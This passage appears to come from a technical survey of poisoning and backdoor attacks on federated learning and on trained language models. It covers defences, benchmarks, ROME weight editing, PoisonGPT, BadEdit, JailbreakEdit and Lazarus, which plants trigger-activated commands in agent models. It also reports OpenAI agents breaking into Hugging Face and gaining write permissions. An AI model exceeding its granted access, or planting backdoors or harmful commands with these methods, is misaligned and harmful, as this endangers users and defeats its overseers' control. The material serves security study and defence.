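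Zhang and colleagues tested image models with 20 clients and a news recommender with 50. The malicious clients could alternate between honest and poisoned updates. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 82% without an attack and at least 80% under all three attacks, even when 60% of clients were malicious. A method that depends on an honest majority could not do this, but this one relies on trusted clients instead. The artificial updates mattered little, since removing the generator lowered the news recommender's performance by only about 0.1 points in a test with 10% malicious clients.

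Projecting updates onto two dimensions also lets an attacker hide changes, because a malicious update can resemble those from honest clients in the projection and differ in all the directions it discards. Zhang and colleagues built such an attack, and accuracy fell only to 94.7% with 60% malicious clients. Their theoretical bound on the hidden difference grows with the number of parameters, so the good result depends more on the attack they chose than on the bound.

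Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, start from the fact that clients often compress updates to save bandwidth. Their method, CRAFT, works as follows:

1. The server decompresses the updates and puts them on a common scale.
2. It compresses and decompresses each one again, and records five numbers: the relative error, the change in direction, the mean squared error, the change in the share of near-zero values, and the compression ratio. These form the update's footprint.
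3. It finds the smallest ball centered on one client's footprint that contains a majority of all footprints.
4. It gives each client a weight of 1/(1 + (2*d*)<sup>4</sup>), where *d* is the distance from the ball's center divided by its radius, and takes a weighted median of the updates.

A footprint halfway to the edge of the ball gets a weight of 0.5, and one at the edge gets about 0.06. The server computes the footprints itself, so a malicious client cannot submit false ones.

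With 9 malicious clients among 25 and IID data, CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and was within 1.7 points of the best in the rest. DnC was never more than 3.7 points behind CRAFT, but it needs an upper bound on the number of attackers, which CRAFT does not. The extra compression raised the server's time per round from 0.40 to 1.35 seconds on CIFAR-10.

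When Shome and Eiers made the data less even, the attackers' combined weight under Min-Max rose from 0.28% to 1.21%, still far below their 36% share of the clients. They did not test backdoors, which may need only a small change in a few parameters and so might barely alter the footprint.

### How secure aggregation hides an update

Suppose two clients want to send updates of +0.10 and −0.04 to one parameter. They first agree on a secret random number, say 7.31. One client adds it to its update and sends 7.41, while the other subtracts it and sends −7.35. The server adds the two messages and gets 0.06, the correct sum, but neither message alone reveals the client's update. Real protocols do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so a masked value looks completely random.

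With only two clients, either can work out the other's update by subtracting its own from the sum. With more clients, every pair shares a mask, and all the masks cancel in the total. If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore give one another shares of their secrets beforehand, so that if enough of them remain, they can help the server remove the leftover masks.

This requires extra computation and messages. In the basic scheme with 1,000 clients, each client shares masks with 999 others. For a model with 1.6 million parameters, each client must generate about 1.6 billion random numbers per round.

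If the first client is malicious and sends +3.00 instead of +0.10, its message becomes 10.31, which looks no more suspicious than 7.41. The server cannot clip the update, measure its angle or compare it with others. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold assumes no secure aggregation, and FLTrust, DnC, DeepSight, FLAME, GShield, EnCAgg and CRAFT also need individual updates. CRFL is the exception because it modifies only the global model.

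Individual updates can reveal information about a client's data, but hiding them from the server removes most of the evidence of poisoning, so an operator has to choose which risk to accept.

### Checking updates that stay hidden

Clients can help the server screen updates it cannot see by proving something about them. In the RoFL system, each client commits to its update cryptographically and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update is within a set bound and reveals nothing else about it. If the bound is 0.1, a client that tries to send +3.00 cannot produce a valid proof, and the server rejects its message.

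This gives secure aggregation the same protection as norm clipping, and the same weakness against small, repeated changes. The proofs take much more computation than masking, and the work grows with the number of parameters. If the bound applies to each parameter separately, the server could ask for proofs on only a random sample of parameters. If it checked 1% of them, it would almost certainly catch a client that broke the bound in 1,000 parameters, but it would miss one that broke it in 100 about 37% of the time.

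Alternatively, the server can run secure aggregation within groups of clients and apply a robust rule to the group averages, as in bucketing. Smaller groups limit poisoning more but reveal more about each client.

| Clients per group | Number of groups | Expected share of groups with a malicious client |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 19% |
| 5 | 20 | 42% |
| 10 | 10 | 67% |

With groups of ten, most group averages contain a malicious update, so taking the median of those averages no longer protects the model. Groups of two leave a clear majority of the averages free of malicious updates, but each client's update is then hidden only by being averaged with one other. Grouping does reduce the work of masking, since clients share masks only within their own group.

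As a third option, the server can run the aggregation program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Clients check signed evidence of which program is running there, then encrypt their updates so that only that program can decrypt them. The program can apply Krum, FLTrust or any other method to individual updates and release only the new global model.

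Running the screening rule in protected hardware avoids computation-heavy proofs about each update, but encryption and protected memory slow the rule down, particularly if it compares every pair of large updates. Clients must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw that leaks protected memory would expose every update at once. Malicious updates that the rule would mistake for honest ones on an ordinary server still pass when it runs in protected hardware.

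### Noise that limits an attacker, and noise that hides one

Differential privacy limits how much the trained model can depend on any one participant. The server usually clips each update and adds random noise to the sum. In the strictest version, changing one client's contribution can alter the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

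The guarantee also covers malicious contributions. Suppose training would produce a model with a certain backdoor behavior 0.1% of the time without an attack. With ε = 0.5 for the whole of training, one malicious client can raise this to at most about 0.16%. Ten malicious clients together can raise it by a factor of up to *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, to almost 15%. At ε = 8, the limit for even one client is a factor of 2,981, so the guarantee gives no useful protection in this example.

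The calculation also assumes that malicious clients obey the clipping limit. Under secure aggregation, the server can enforce this limit only with bounded-update proofs or trusted hardware. Stronger noise makes the model less accurate for everyone.

Noise makes screening harder when clients add it themselves before sending their updates. In the six-client example from the earlier sections, the honest updates had a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If each honest client adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the updates grows to about 1.02. A malicious client can then send −0.03, which is opposite in sign to the honest mean, and still be only one standard deviation from that mean. The DP-Poison attack hides malicious changes in the noise that the server expects.

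Sameera and colleagues found that GShield outperformed other defenses when they added differential privacy and 25% of clients were malicious. But those clients flipped the labels of half their examples and did not try to exploit the noise that differential privacy adds.

### Fake clients and genuine devices

Most screening methods assume that most clients are honest, which is only as reliable as the check on who may join. If anyone can register, an attacker can outnumber 1,000 honest clients by creating 1,001 fake ones. A consortium of hospitals can tie each client to a contract and a cryptographic key, but an operator training across phones has to vet devices it has never seen before and cannot rely on accounts alone. Fung and colleagues assume that an attacker can get past account verification by creating accounts or taking over honest ones.

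Client attestation makes fake identities harder to create. Each device's hardware signs evidence that the device is genuine and running the approved app, and the server refuses updates without this evidence. This blocks the emulated phones that MPAF and PoisonedFL can use. If the evidence also shows that the approved training program produced the update, an attacker can no longer write an update by hand and has to resort to data poisoning.

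That restriction matters because data poisoning was much weaker in the experiments on planting backdoors. But attestation cannot verify that a picture has the right label, and an attacker can buy genuine phones. It also fails if malware takes control of the app after the check, or if someone extracts the device's signing key. Strict checks may also exclude people with older phones, including some whose data is needed for training.

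### When the server is dishonest

The defenses so far protect the server from its clients. A dishonest server operator can overwrite the global model, but the survey *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) lists subtler options. The operator can change how much weight each client gets, send different models to different clients, or work with malicious clients to plant a backdoor. In a federation of ten equal clients, raising an accomplice's weight from 10% to 50% increases its update's contribution as much as multiplying the update by five, and no client receives an unusual message.

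Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server but does not stop model tampering. A dishonest server can also undermine this privacy by grouping one real client with fake ones, then subtracting the fake updates from the sum to recover the real update.

Clients can detect some of this if they cooperate. Ten hospitals can compare digests of the models they received to check whether the server sent them all the same one. Phones would need a public log to do this. Matching digests do not show that the server combined the updates correctly, so the server also has to publish a proof that the new model follows from the clients' committed updates and the agreed weights. This is called verifiable aggregation. It adds computation in every round, and it cannot show that clients computed their updates honestly. Clients also need a way to check how the server chose the participants, since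 it could combine the updates correctly and still select its accomplices every time.

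## How well poisoning works under realistic conditions

Most of the experiments described so far give the attacker between 10% and 50% of the clients. For a keyboard like Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google Research, argued that nobody can attack on that scale. They concluded that phone federations are highly robust to untargeted poisoning, even with defenses that take little computation. Later studies agree that laboratory tests can exaggerate the danger, but the size of attack they consider realistic differs by a factor of up to a thousand.

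### What an attacker could afford

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to control up to 0.1% of clients for data poisoning, but only up to 0.01% for model poisoning, because model poisoning requires breaking into each device. Both figures are informed judgments rather than measurements, based on an earlier survey and on discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop.

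The argument behind them is mostly about cost. An attacker could buy phones and remove their security restrictions, rent an undetected botnet, or compromise a popular app. At about $25 a phone, buying 0.01% of a billion clients would cost $2.5 million, and buying 25% would cost $6.25 billion. The attacker must then hide from antimalware and anti-abuse checks, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with that much control over phones could earn money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's maker might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server as well.

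This reasoning applies best to criminals who want money. A government might have other motives and could easily afford $2.5 million. The estimate also assumes that the operator keeps out fake clients, which cost far less than phones.

### Accuracy when attackers are rare

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares in simulated federations of 34,000 clients for handwriting, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 5,000 for shopping records. The server selected 25 or 50 clients per round. The table gives accuracy under plain averaging.

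| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives different losses for handwriting, about 2 points under model poisoning and 5 under data poisoning. The nine-point loss on shopping records is still hard to reconcile with "highly robust", because the paper calls a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a production system.

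The researchers reported the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, which also makes plain averaging look more robust than it is. Under plain averaging, one oversized update can ruin the model. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, about 0.5% of rounds include a malicious client, so the chance of at least one such round in 500 is about 92%. The reported accuracy may therefore belong to a model from before the damage. An operator who tests every version and keeps old checkpoints could go back to that model, but one who releases the last version could not. Large production systems select up to 5,000 clients per round, and at that size about 39% of rounds would include a malicious client.

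The evidence is much stronger for defenses that need little computation. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm clipping and did not fall with the other two.

Limiting how many examples each client may train on helps against data poisoning. In the strongest CIFAR-10 attack, each malicious client trained on 50,000 mislabeled images, while an honest client had about 50. In tests on handwriting and photographs, poisoning had a negligible effect even when each malicious client trained on a thousand times as many examples as the average honest client, as long as no more than 1% of clients were malicious. The training program can enforce such a limit because a data poisoner, by definition, does not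 control the program.

None of these results cover backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple mislabeling can plant a backdoor in a federation with advanced defenses, although the same technique has no effect as an untargeted attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction backdoor reached 50% accuracy when the attacker controlled 0.01% of the clients, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

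### Backdoors with uneven data and devices

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026; not the group behind FedGraph), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors under conditions meant to resemble real use. Their software, TFLlib, simulated 100 clients. Each round, the server selected ten at random and averaged their updates without any defense. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious. These could share information with each other but could not see honest clients' updates.

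In the "practical" setting, clients held different mixes of classes, slower devices trained for fewer passes, and devices with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver their updates. In the "ideal" setting, the data were IID (except for one handwriting dataset that keeps each writer's characters together) and all devices were equally fast and reliable. Image models trained for 2,000 rounds, and text and tabular models trained for 500.

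Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on images: model replacement, the distributed backdoor, the edge-case backdoor, Neurotoxin, CerP and A3FL. CerP coordinates several malicious clients, and A3FL keeps adapting its trigger during training. They tested only the first four on text and tabular data. They averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of training and measured how much it fluctuated, because an unstable attack may happen to be at its peak when training ends.

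In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. The practical results, which the paper gives as plots, varied much more:

| Data | Result in the practical setting |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Several attacks still had high success rates, but some fluctuated widely |
| Film reviews and news articles | Several attacks stayed strong, and the strongest did little damage to ordinary accuracy |
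| Hospital discharge records | The edge-case backdoor worked at every malicious share; the other three did much worse |
| Shopping records | The distributed backdoor did well at one malicious share, but ordinary accuracy collapsed there; model replacement mostly failed |

Adding malicious clients did not always strengthen an attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors remain a threat but are less reliable than earlier tests suggested. They advise operators to watch for sudden drops in accuracy and unusual fluctuations. Such monitoring would have caught the distributed backdoor on shopping records, but probably not the edge-case backdoor on hospital records, which only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

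The study's design leaves some doubt about why the attacks weakened. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to random selection, but the settings they list for the two conditions differ only in data, devices and connections. They also rule out scaled updates as unrealistic because scaling harms ordinary accuracy, yet they test model replacement, which works by scaling. The paper does not give the scaling factors, so the attack's poor results are hard to interpret. It also omits results for untargeted attacks, although TFLlib includes several, so it neither confirms nor contradicts what Shejwalkar and colleagues found about them.

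A malicious share of 1% to 10% is 100 to 1,000 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for model poisoning. In a federation of 100 clients, the smallest possible malicious share is 1%, which is a single client.

### How often a malicious client gets selected

Chen and colleagues support their case with two calculations about random selection. One concerns the many earlier attacks that need malicious clients to take part in several consecutive rounds. If the server selects a tenth of the clients each round, the chance that it selects a given client five times in a row is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.00001, which they call "almost impossible".

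That is correct for one particular client. An attacker who controls several clients needs only one of them in each round, and it can be a different one every time. With *c* malicious clients among 100, the chance that a round of ten includes at least one is

$$p = 1-\binom{100-c}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}$$

and the chance for five successive rounds is *p*<sup>5</sup>.

| Malicious clients among 100 | At least one in a given round | At least one in each of five successive rounds |
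|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 53% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 67% | 13% |

With ten malicious clients, the first streak of five such rounds comes after about 19 rounds on average, so an attacker can expect many such streaks in 500 rounds of training. Random selection is a serious obstacle for an attacker with one compromised phone, but a much smaller one with the largest number of malicious clients that Chen and colleagues tested.

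Their other calculation concerns attacks that need at least four malicious clients in a round of ten. They write that an attacker must compromise 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. That number fits a formula that lets the server pick the same client twice. Without repeats, the attacker needs 69, which hardly changes the conclusion. But few attacks need four malicious clients in a round, let alone in 99% of rounds. Model replacement needs one client in one round. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, four or more appear in about 0.8% of rounds, or about four rounds in 500.

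### Defenses that platforms include

Chen and colleagues also checked which poisoning defenses come with 14 federated learning platforms. Some of the platforms run real federations, and others only simulate them.

| Defense listed | Industry platforms | Academic platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | IBM FL | None |
| Krum and Bulyan | FedScope (Alibaba) | Flower |
| None | TensorFlow Federated (Google), FLUTE (Microsoft), FATE (WeBank), MindSpore Federated (Huawei), PySyft (OpenMined), FedLearner (ByteDance), PaddleFL (Baidu) | FedScale, FedML, FedLab, PFLlib |

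The table probably understates the protection available. Twelve of the 14 platforms, all but FATE and FedLearner, support differential privacy, which usually involves clipping each update. Clipping takes little computation and worked very well in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests. However, users of these platforms don't necessarily turn differential privacy on.

The same survey weakens one of the reasons for ruling out scaled updates. Chen and colleagues point out that more than half of the industry platforms lack secure aggregation, so their servers could notice an oversized update. But three of the five platforms without it support homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted updates and can also hide individual updates from it.

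### What the 2025 benchmarks found

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 50 leading papers had tested their defenses. Two of the researchers also worked on the 2022 study of production systems, so the review isn't an independent check on that study.

| Choice in the experiments | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | About 30% |
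| Gave clients IID data | About 50% |
| Had clients send an update after every training step | About 40% |
| Used simple attacks, such as noise or flipped labels | About 40% |
| Tested a phone-style federation | 24% |
| Reported accuracy for individual clients | 4% |

According to the abstract, 30% of the works reviewed used only MNIST, while the main text says less clearly that MNIST makes up 30% of the works. Either way, MNIST's handwritten digits are a poor test of defenses. With 20% malicious clients and the trimmed mean as the defense, accuracy fell by less than one point on MNIST but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. FLDetector, which compares each client's update with a prediction based on its past updates, caught every malicious client on MNIST but none on handwriting from many different writers.

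Easy datasets and weak attacks make defenses look better than they are, but other experimental choices exaggerate the attacks. When clients sent an update after every training step, an attack lowered accuracy at recognizing digits from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. When clients trained for longer between updates, the model reached 98% in only 50 rounds, which left the attacker less time, and the attack lowered accuracy only to 96%.

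Khan and colleagues also tested a next-word prediction model trained on posts by about 300,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, with 50 users selected per round. Under plain averaging, an attack by 20% of the clients did serious damage. Attacks by less than a few percent of clients did none, although the paper gives the threshold as 5% in one sentence and 2% in another. Shejwalkar and colleagues had measured losses with only 0.01% of clients attacking. Different attacks may explain the discrepancy, since Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack sent arbitrarily large updates, while Khan and colleagues used Fang and colleagues' method.

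The results of FLPoison, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, suggest a more pessimistic conclusion. It combined 15 attacks with 17 defenses, two datasets, two training methods, and IID or non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 settings. Every client took part in every round. The table shows accuracy averaged over the defenses, training methods and data splits.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
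|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 71% |
| Random noise | 67% | 50% |
| Reversed updates | 58% | 54% |
| A Little Is Enough | 58% | 70% |
| Fang | 61% | 51% |
| Min-Max | 60% | 66% |
| Mimic | 94% | 66% |

A Little Is Enough ruined many digit-recognition models but barely affected CIFAR-10 models, so an attack's results on one dataset are a poor guide to its results on another. The crude attacks did well on average because many of the defenses do not filter out large updates. These attacks are much less of a threat to an operator who uses a good robust aggregation rule.

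BadNets, the simplest of the backdoor attacks, worked best. Malicious clients add a fixed pattern to some training images, change their labels and then train as usual. Across all the defenses, its success rate averaged 73% on digits and 74% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58% and 57% for model replacement and 52% and 26% for Neurotoxin. Earlier experiments had found data poisoning much weaker than scaled updates, at least when the attacker had a single round. With full participation, a data poisoner can contribute to every round's average and doesn't need to send an update that stands out. Zhang and colleagues add that the more elaborate attacks depend on settings the attacker must adjust for each dataset.

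The defenses were again least effective on non-IID data. Across both datasets, only FLTrust averaged about 80% accuracy against untargeted attacks, while the next best defenses, including norm clipping, averaged about 66%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defense exists for non-IID data. This is consistent with the finding that norm clipping protects federations of phones, because much of the protection there came from attackers being rare and clients being selected at random.

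*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a backdoor benchmark that includes larger federations, the largest with 660,120 Twitter users. It selects clients at random and starts the attack once the model has converged. The attack lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 more to see whether the backdoor fades. The benchmark assumes that the attacker controls 10% of clients, which would be about 66,000 of the Twitter users and is far from realistic by Shejwalkar and colleagues' standards.

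While collecting code for the benchmark, Dao and colleagues found errors that cast doubt on some published results. Most attacks added the trigger after the program had normalized the picture, although a real attacker can change only the picture itself. A3FL's code allowed pixel values that no real picture could produce, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. Neurotoxin's code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, so its published results for how long the backdoor lasts may be too optimistic. The code for another attack, 3DFed, contained a faulty version of the defense DeepSight that was worse at detecting malicious updates.

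### One hospital among ten

The case that federated learning is robust to poisoning depends on having many clients, each with a small chance of being selected in any round. A consortium of ten hospitals meets neither condition, because each hospital supplies about a tenth of the average in every round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning impractical in such groups. Banks and hospitals sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software, and risk prosecution if they cheat. An outsider would have to stay inside a member's systems throughout training, whereas most data breaches, they argue, are brief and involve only the theft of information. These are reasons to expect few attacks, but they would not weaken an attack that did occur. An employee with access to the training program would not need to break in, and a supplier that provides the same program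 to every member could compromise all of them at once.

The data poisoning simulation had 50 institutions, each collecting records from many people. A small share of those people submitted poisoned records, either spread across the institutions or concentrated in a few. Neither arrangement had much effect, even under plain averaging, because honest records or honest institutions outweighed the poisoned ones. The simulation covers dishonest patients or customers, but not an institution that manipulates its own update.

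Most defenses in FLPoison did badly when clients' data differed widely, as the data of consortium members often do. Every client in FLPoison also took part in every round, which makes its setup more like a consortium of hospitals than a federation of phones. Its pessimistic results are therefore a better guide for hospitals than the optimistic results for norm clipping, which apply mainly to phones.

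One advantage of a consortium is that it can keep records of each member's updates, investigate an odd one and demand an explanation, which is impractical with a phone that takes part once.

### The missing record of real attacks

The evidence on both sides comes from simulations. Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues cite a confirmed case of someone poisoning a federated learning system in production. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare or not worth the trouble, because a successful attack could easily go unnoticed.

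Small losses of accuracy and dormant backdoors are easy to miss, and a malicious update can look like one from a faulty device. In a phone federation with secure aggregation, an investigator would have no individual updates or lasting client identities to examine. Production data are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot look for signs of an attack, and a company that finds one may prefer not to report it.

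Suppose, for illustration, that operators detect one poisoning in ten and disclose one in five of those they detect. Then 2% of attacks would become public, and after ten successful attacks there would still be an 82% chance that none had. The lack of reports would be stronger evidence that attacks are rare if operators regularly searched for poisoning and published the results, including when they found nothing.

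## Replacing or editing a trained model before deployment

An attacker who can write to a finished model's file can tamper with the model directly, without having to get an update past a server. The crudest method is to replace the approved file with a different one under the same name. If the substitute has the same layers and parameter names, the serving program loads it without an error. Checking the file's size won't reveal the swap either, because size depends on the number of parameters and the bits per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up about 16 gigabytes whatever the values are. The substitute can be as simple as an older version with a known flaw, or a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests.

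### Where a substitution can happen

| Place | What the attacker does | Who receives the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Training storage | Overwrites a checkpoint before testing | Everyone, since later fine-tuning, testing and conversion all start from that file |
| Company registry | Uploads a new version, or moves the "production" label to another file | Every service that fetches the model by its label |
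| Public hub | Publishes under a lookalike name, or takes over the real publisher's account | Anyone who downloads the copy or builds on it |
| Mirror | Alters the mirror's copy only | That mirror's users, while the publisher's own copy stays clean |
| Deployment pipeline | Changes the setting that decides which file to load | Production users, after the tests have finished |

A model replaced before the owner tests it reaches more people, but it must then pass those tests. An attacker can avoid them by replacing the model afterward, but anyone who compares the digests of the tested and running files will see that they differ.

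*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists model checkpoints, software packages, prompt templates and training datasets among the parts of an agent that an attacker can corrupt before deployment. It notes that one malicious entry in a shared plugin registry can reach every agent that installs plugins automatically. Similarly, a corrupted model update can reach every service that always fetches the newest version of that model.

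Comparing digests often doesn't help on public hubs. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that people who run open models often use a quantized, fine-tuned or merged copy that a third party uploaded. Such a copy is supposed to differ from the original, so a different digest isn't evidence of tampering.

OpenAI agents broke into the model hub Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps, and said that checks had found its container images and published packages clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that the agents had obtained write permissions, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in the software it released.

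### Intruders, insiders and suppliers

An outside intruder may have little time before someone notices the break-in. The change to the model file can also look odd in the logs, for instance if it comes from an unfamiliar machine when no training job is running.

An insider already has permission to write to the storage where the model is kept. An engineer who saves checkpoints every day can save a tampered one without raising an alarm, and probably knows which tests the model will face. Zeng and colleagues regard insiders as the main concern for companies that keep their weights private, since outsiders cannot upload to those companies' storage.

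A dishonest supplier can send a tampered model as the original file, so its digest matches and any signature on it is valid. There may be no clean version to compare it with. The customer can only examine the model's behavior or weights, or limit the harm the model can do.

### Writing a fact into one layer

A substitute model may differ from the original in many ways that a test could detect, but an attacker who edits the original can change one answer and leave nearly everything else the same. The best-known editing technique is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* as a tool for studying how language models store knowledge.

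Each block of a typical language model contains a feed-forward layer, which processes each position in the text separately. The layer's second matrix, *W*, multiplies a vector *k* to produce an output vector *v*. ROME treats *W* as a memory in which *k* is a key that represents a subject, such as the first moon landing, and *v* is a value that encodes what the model will output about that subject.

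In the procedure that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes, the editor runs the model on a sentence about the subject and records the key *k*<sub>0</sub> at the subject's last token (a word or piece of a word). The editor then keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to search for a value *v*<sub>0</sub> that would make the model give the false answer if the layer produced it.

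It remains to change *W* so that it maps *k*<sub>0</sub> to *v*<sub>0</sub> and disturbs other knowledge as little as possible. Let the columns of *K* be the keys already in use, and the columns of *V* their values. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) states the task as a constrained least-squares problem. With *D* as the change to *W*, it is

$$\min_D\ \lVert (W+D)K-V\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (W+D)k_0=v_0$$

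ROME assumes that training has made *W* the best least-squares fit to the old pairs. The error is then the old error, which *D* cannot affect, plus ‖*DK*‖². The matrix *C* = *KK*<sup>⊤</sup> records how often and how strongly the old keys point in each direction, and *r* = *v*<sub>0</sub> − *Wk*<sub>0</sub> is the correction the edit has to make.

Each row *d* of *D*, written as a column vector, can now be solved separately. It has to minimize *d*<sup>⊤</sup>*Cd* while *d*<sup>⊤</sup>*k*<sub>0</sub> equals the matching entry of *r*. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, *Cd* must be a multiple of *k*<sub>0</sub>, so *d* is a multiple of *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>0</sub>. The constraint fixes the multiple, and stacking the rows gives

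$$D=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_0)^{\top}}{k_0^{\top}C^{-1}k_0}$$

This is one column multiplied by one row, so *D* has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer.

An editor doesn't have the full list of old keys, so they have to estimate *C*. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that ROME estimates *C* from a larger body of text, and that it edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The edit can change all of the roughly 67 million entries in the matrix there, but 20,480 numbers are enough to describe the edit.

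### A two-by-two example

Suppose *W* is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. Nine of the ten old keys are (1, 0), and the other is (0, 1). The key for the moon landing is (1, 1), and the attacker wants the layer to return (1, 3) for it, because a larger second number pushes the model towards a false name.

The correction *r* is (0, 2), and *C* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. So *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>0</sub> is (1/9, 1), and its product with *k*<sub>0</sub> is 10/9. Dividing gives the row (0.1, 0.9), and therefore

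$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.2&1.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+D=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.2&2.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The last column below shows what happens if the editor ignores how common each key is and uses the identity matrix for *C*.

| Input | Original output | After the ROME edit | After an edit that ignores frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
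| (1, 1), the moon landing | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), nine old keys | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), one old key | (0, 1) | (0, 2.8) | (0, 2) |
| Total squared error on the ten old keys | 0 | 3.6 | 10 |

Both edits insert the false answer. ROME puts most of the side effects on the rare key, where a test is less likely to find them. Some side effects are unavoidable in two dimensions, but real keys have thousands of dimensions and can overlap much less.

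Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits only one fact at a time, though later methods by the same group change thousands at once. They also note that it edits a fact in only one direction, so a model that falsely completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" may still complete the reversed sentence correctly. A tester who asks the same question in several ways has a better chance of noticing such an edit.

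### PoisonGPT and BadEdit

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of the French company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J-6B credit the first moon landing to Yuri Gagarin, then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a misleading name. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. ToxiGen is a weak test for an edit about space history, but an operator might run this kind of check before adopting a model.

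They published the model under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that made GPT-J. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms, the model's page included a warning that it did not belong to the real group and was for research only, but did not disclose that the model would spread a falsehood. PoisonGPT showed that someone could publish an edited model under such a name, but did not measure how many people would trust the model. The false answer needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about the moon landing could find it.

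*BadEdit* (2024) turned the technique into a backdoor attack that needed only 15 examples and reached success rates of up to 100%. The backdoor survived later fine-tuning. This makes the supplier's position attractive to an attacker, because a customer's fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues describe several kinds of editing attacks developed since then. Some are triggered by a concept rather than a fixed word. JailbreakEdit (2025), DualEdit (2026) and SteerEdit (2026) change feed-forward weights so that a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When an edit spreads an association over several layers, the attacker loses control of the exact wording as the output gets longer. This matters little for propaganda, but it is a problem for computer commands, which usually fail if one character is wrong.

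The security firm Synacktiv describes a similar attacker, who wants an open model of 7 to 12 billion parameters to write insecure code whenever a chosen word appears in a programming request. The attacker makes as few changes to the weights as possible and distributes the model through a hub or a fine-tuning service.

### Seven neurons in an agent

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft solved the problem of exact wording with a method called Lazarus. They target agents, which are models connected to software that runs the commands they write. A short command can be enough to take over the user's account, because it can fetch and run a longer program from elsewhere. The harm is limited by the agent's permissions and hardly at all by the size of the edit.

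Lazarus alters neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer. Each neuron has weights that determine when it becomes active and others that determine which tokens it makes more likely. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Lazarus rewrites the weights of about one dormant neuron for each token of the command. The first neuron becomes active when the trigger is present and makes the command's first token more likely. The second becomes active when the trigger is followed by that token and makes the next token more likely, and so on to the end of the command.

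The trigger can be an ordinary phrase in the user's request, or something the agent comes across while working, such as a server name. In the second case, the user types nothing unusual. The table gives results for this kind of trigger, using a harmless command that only prints a marker.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
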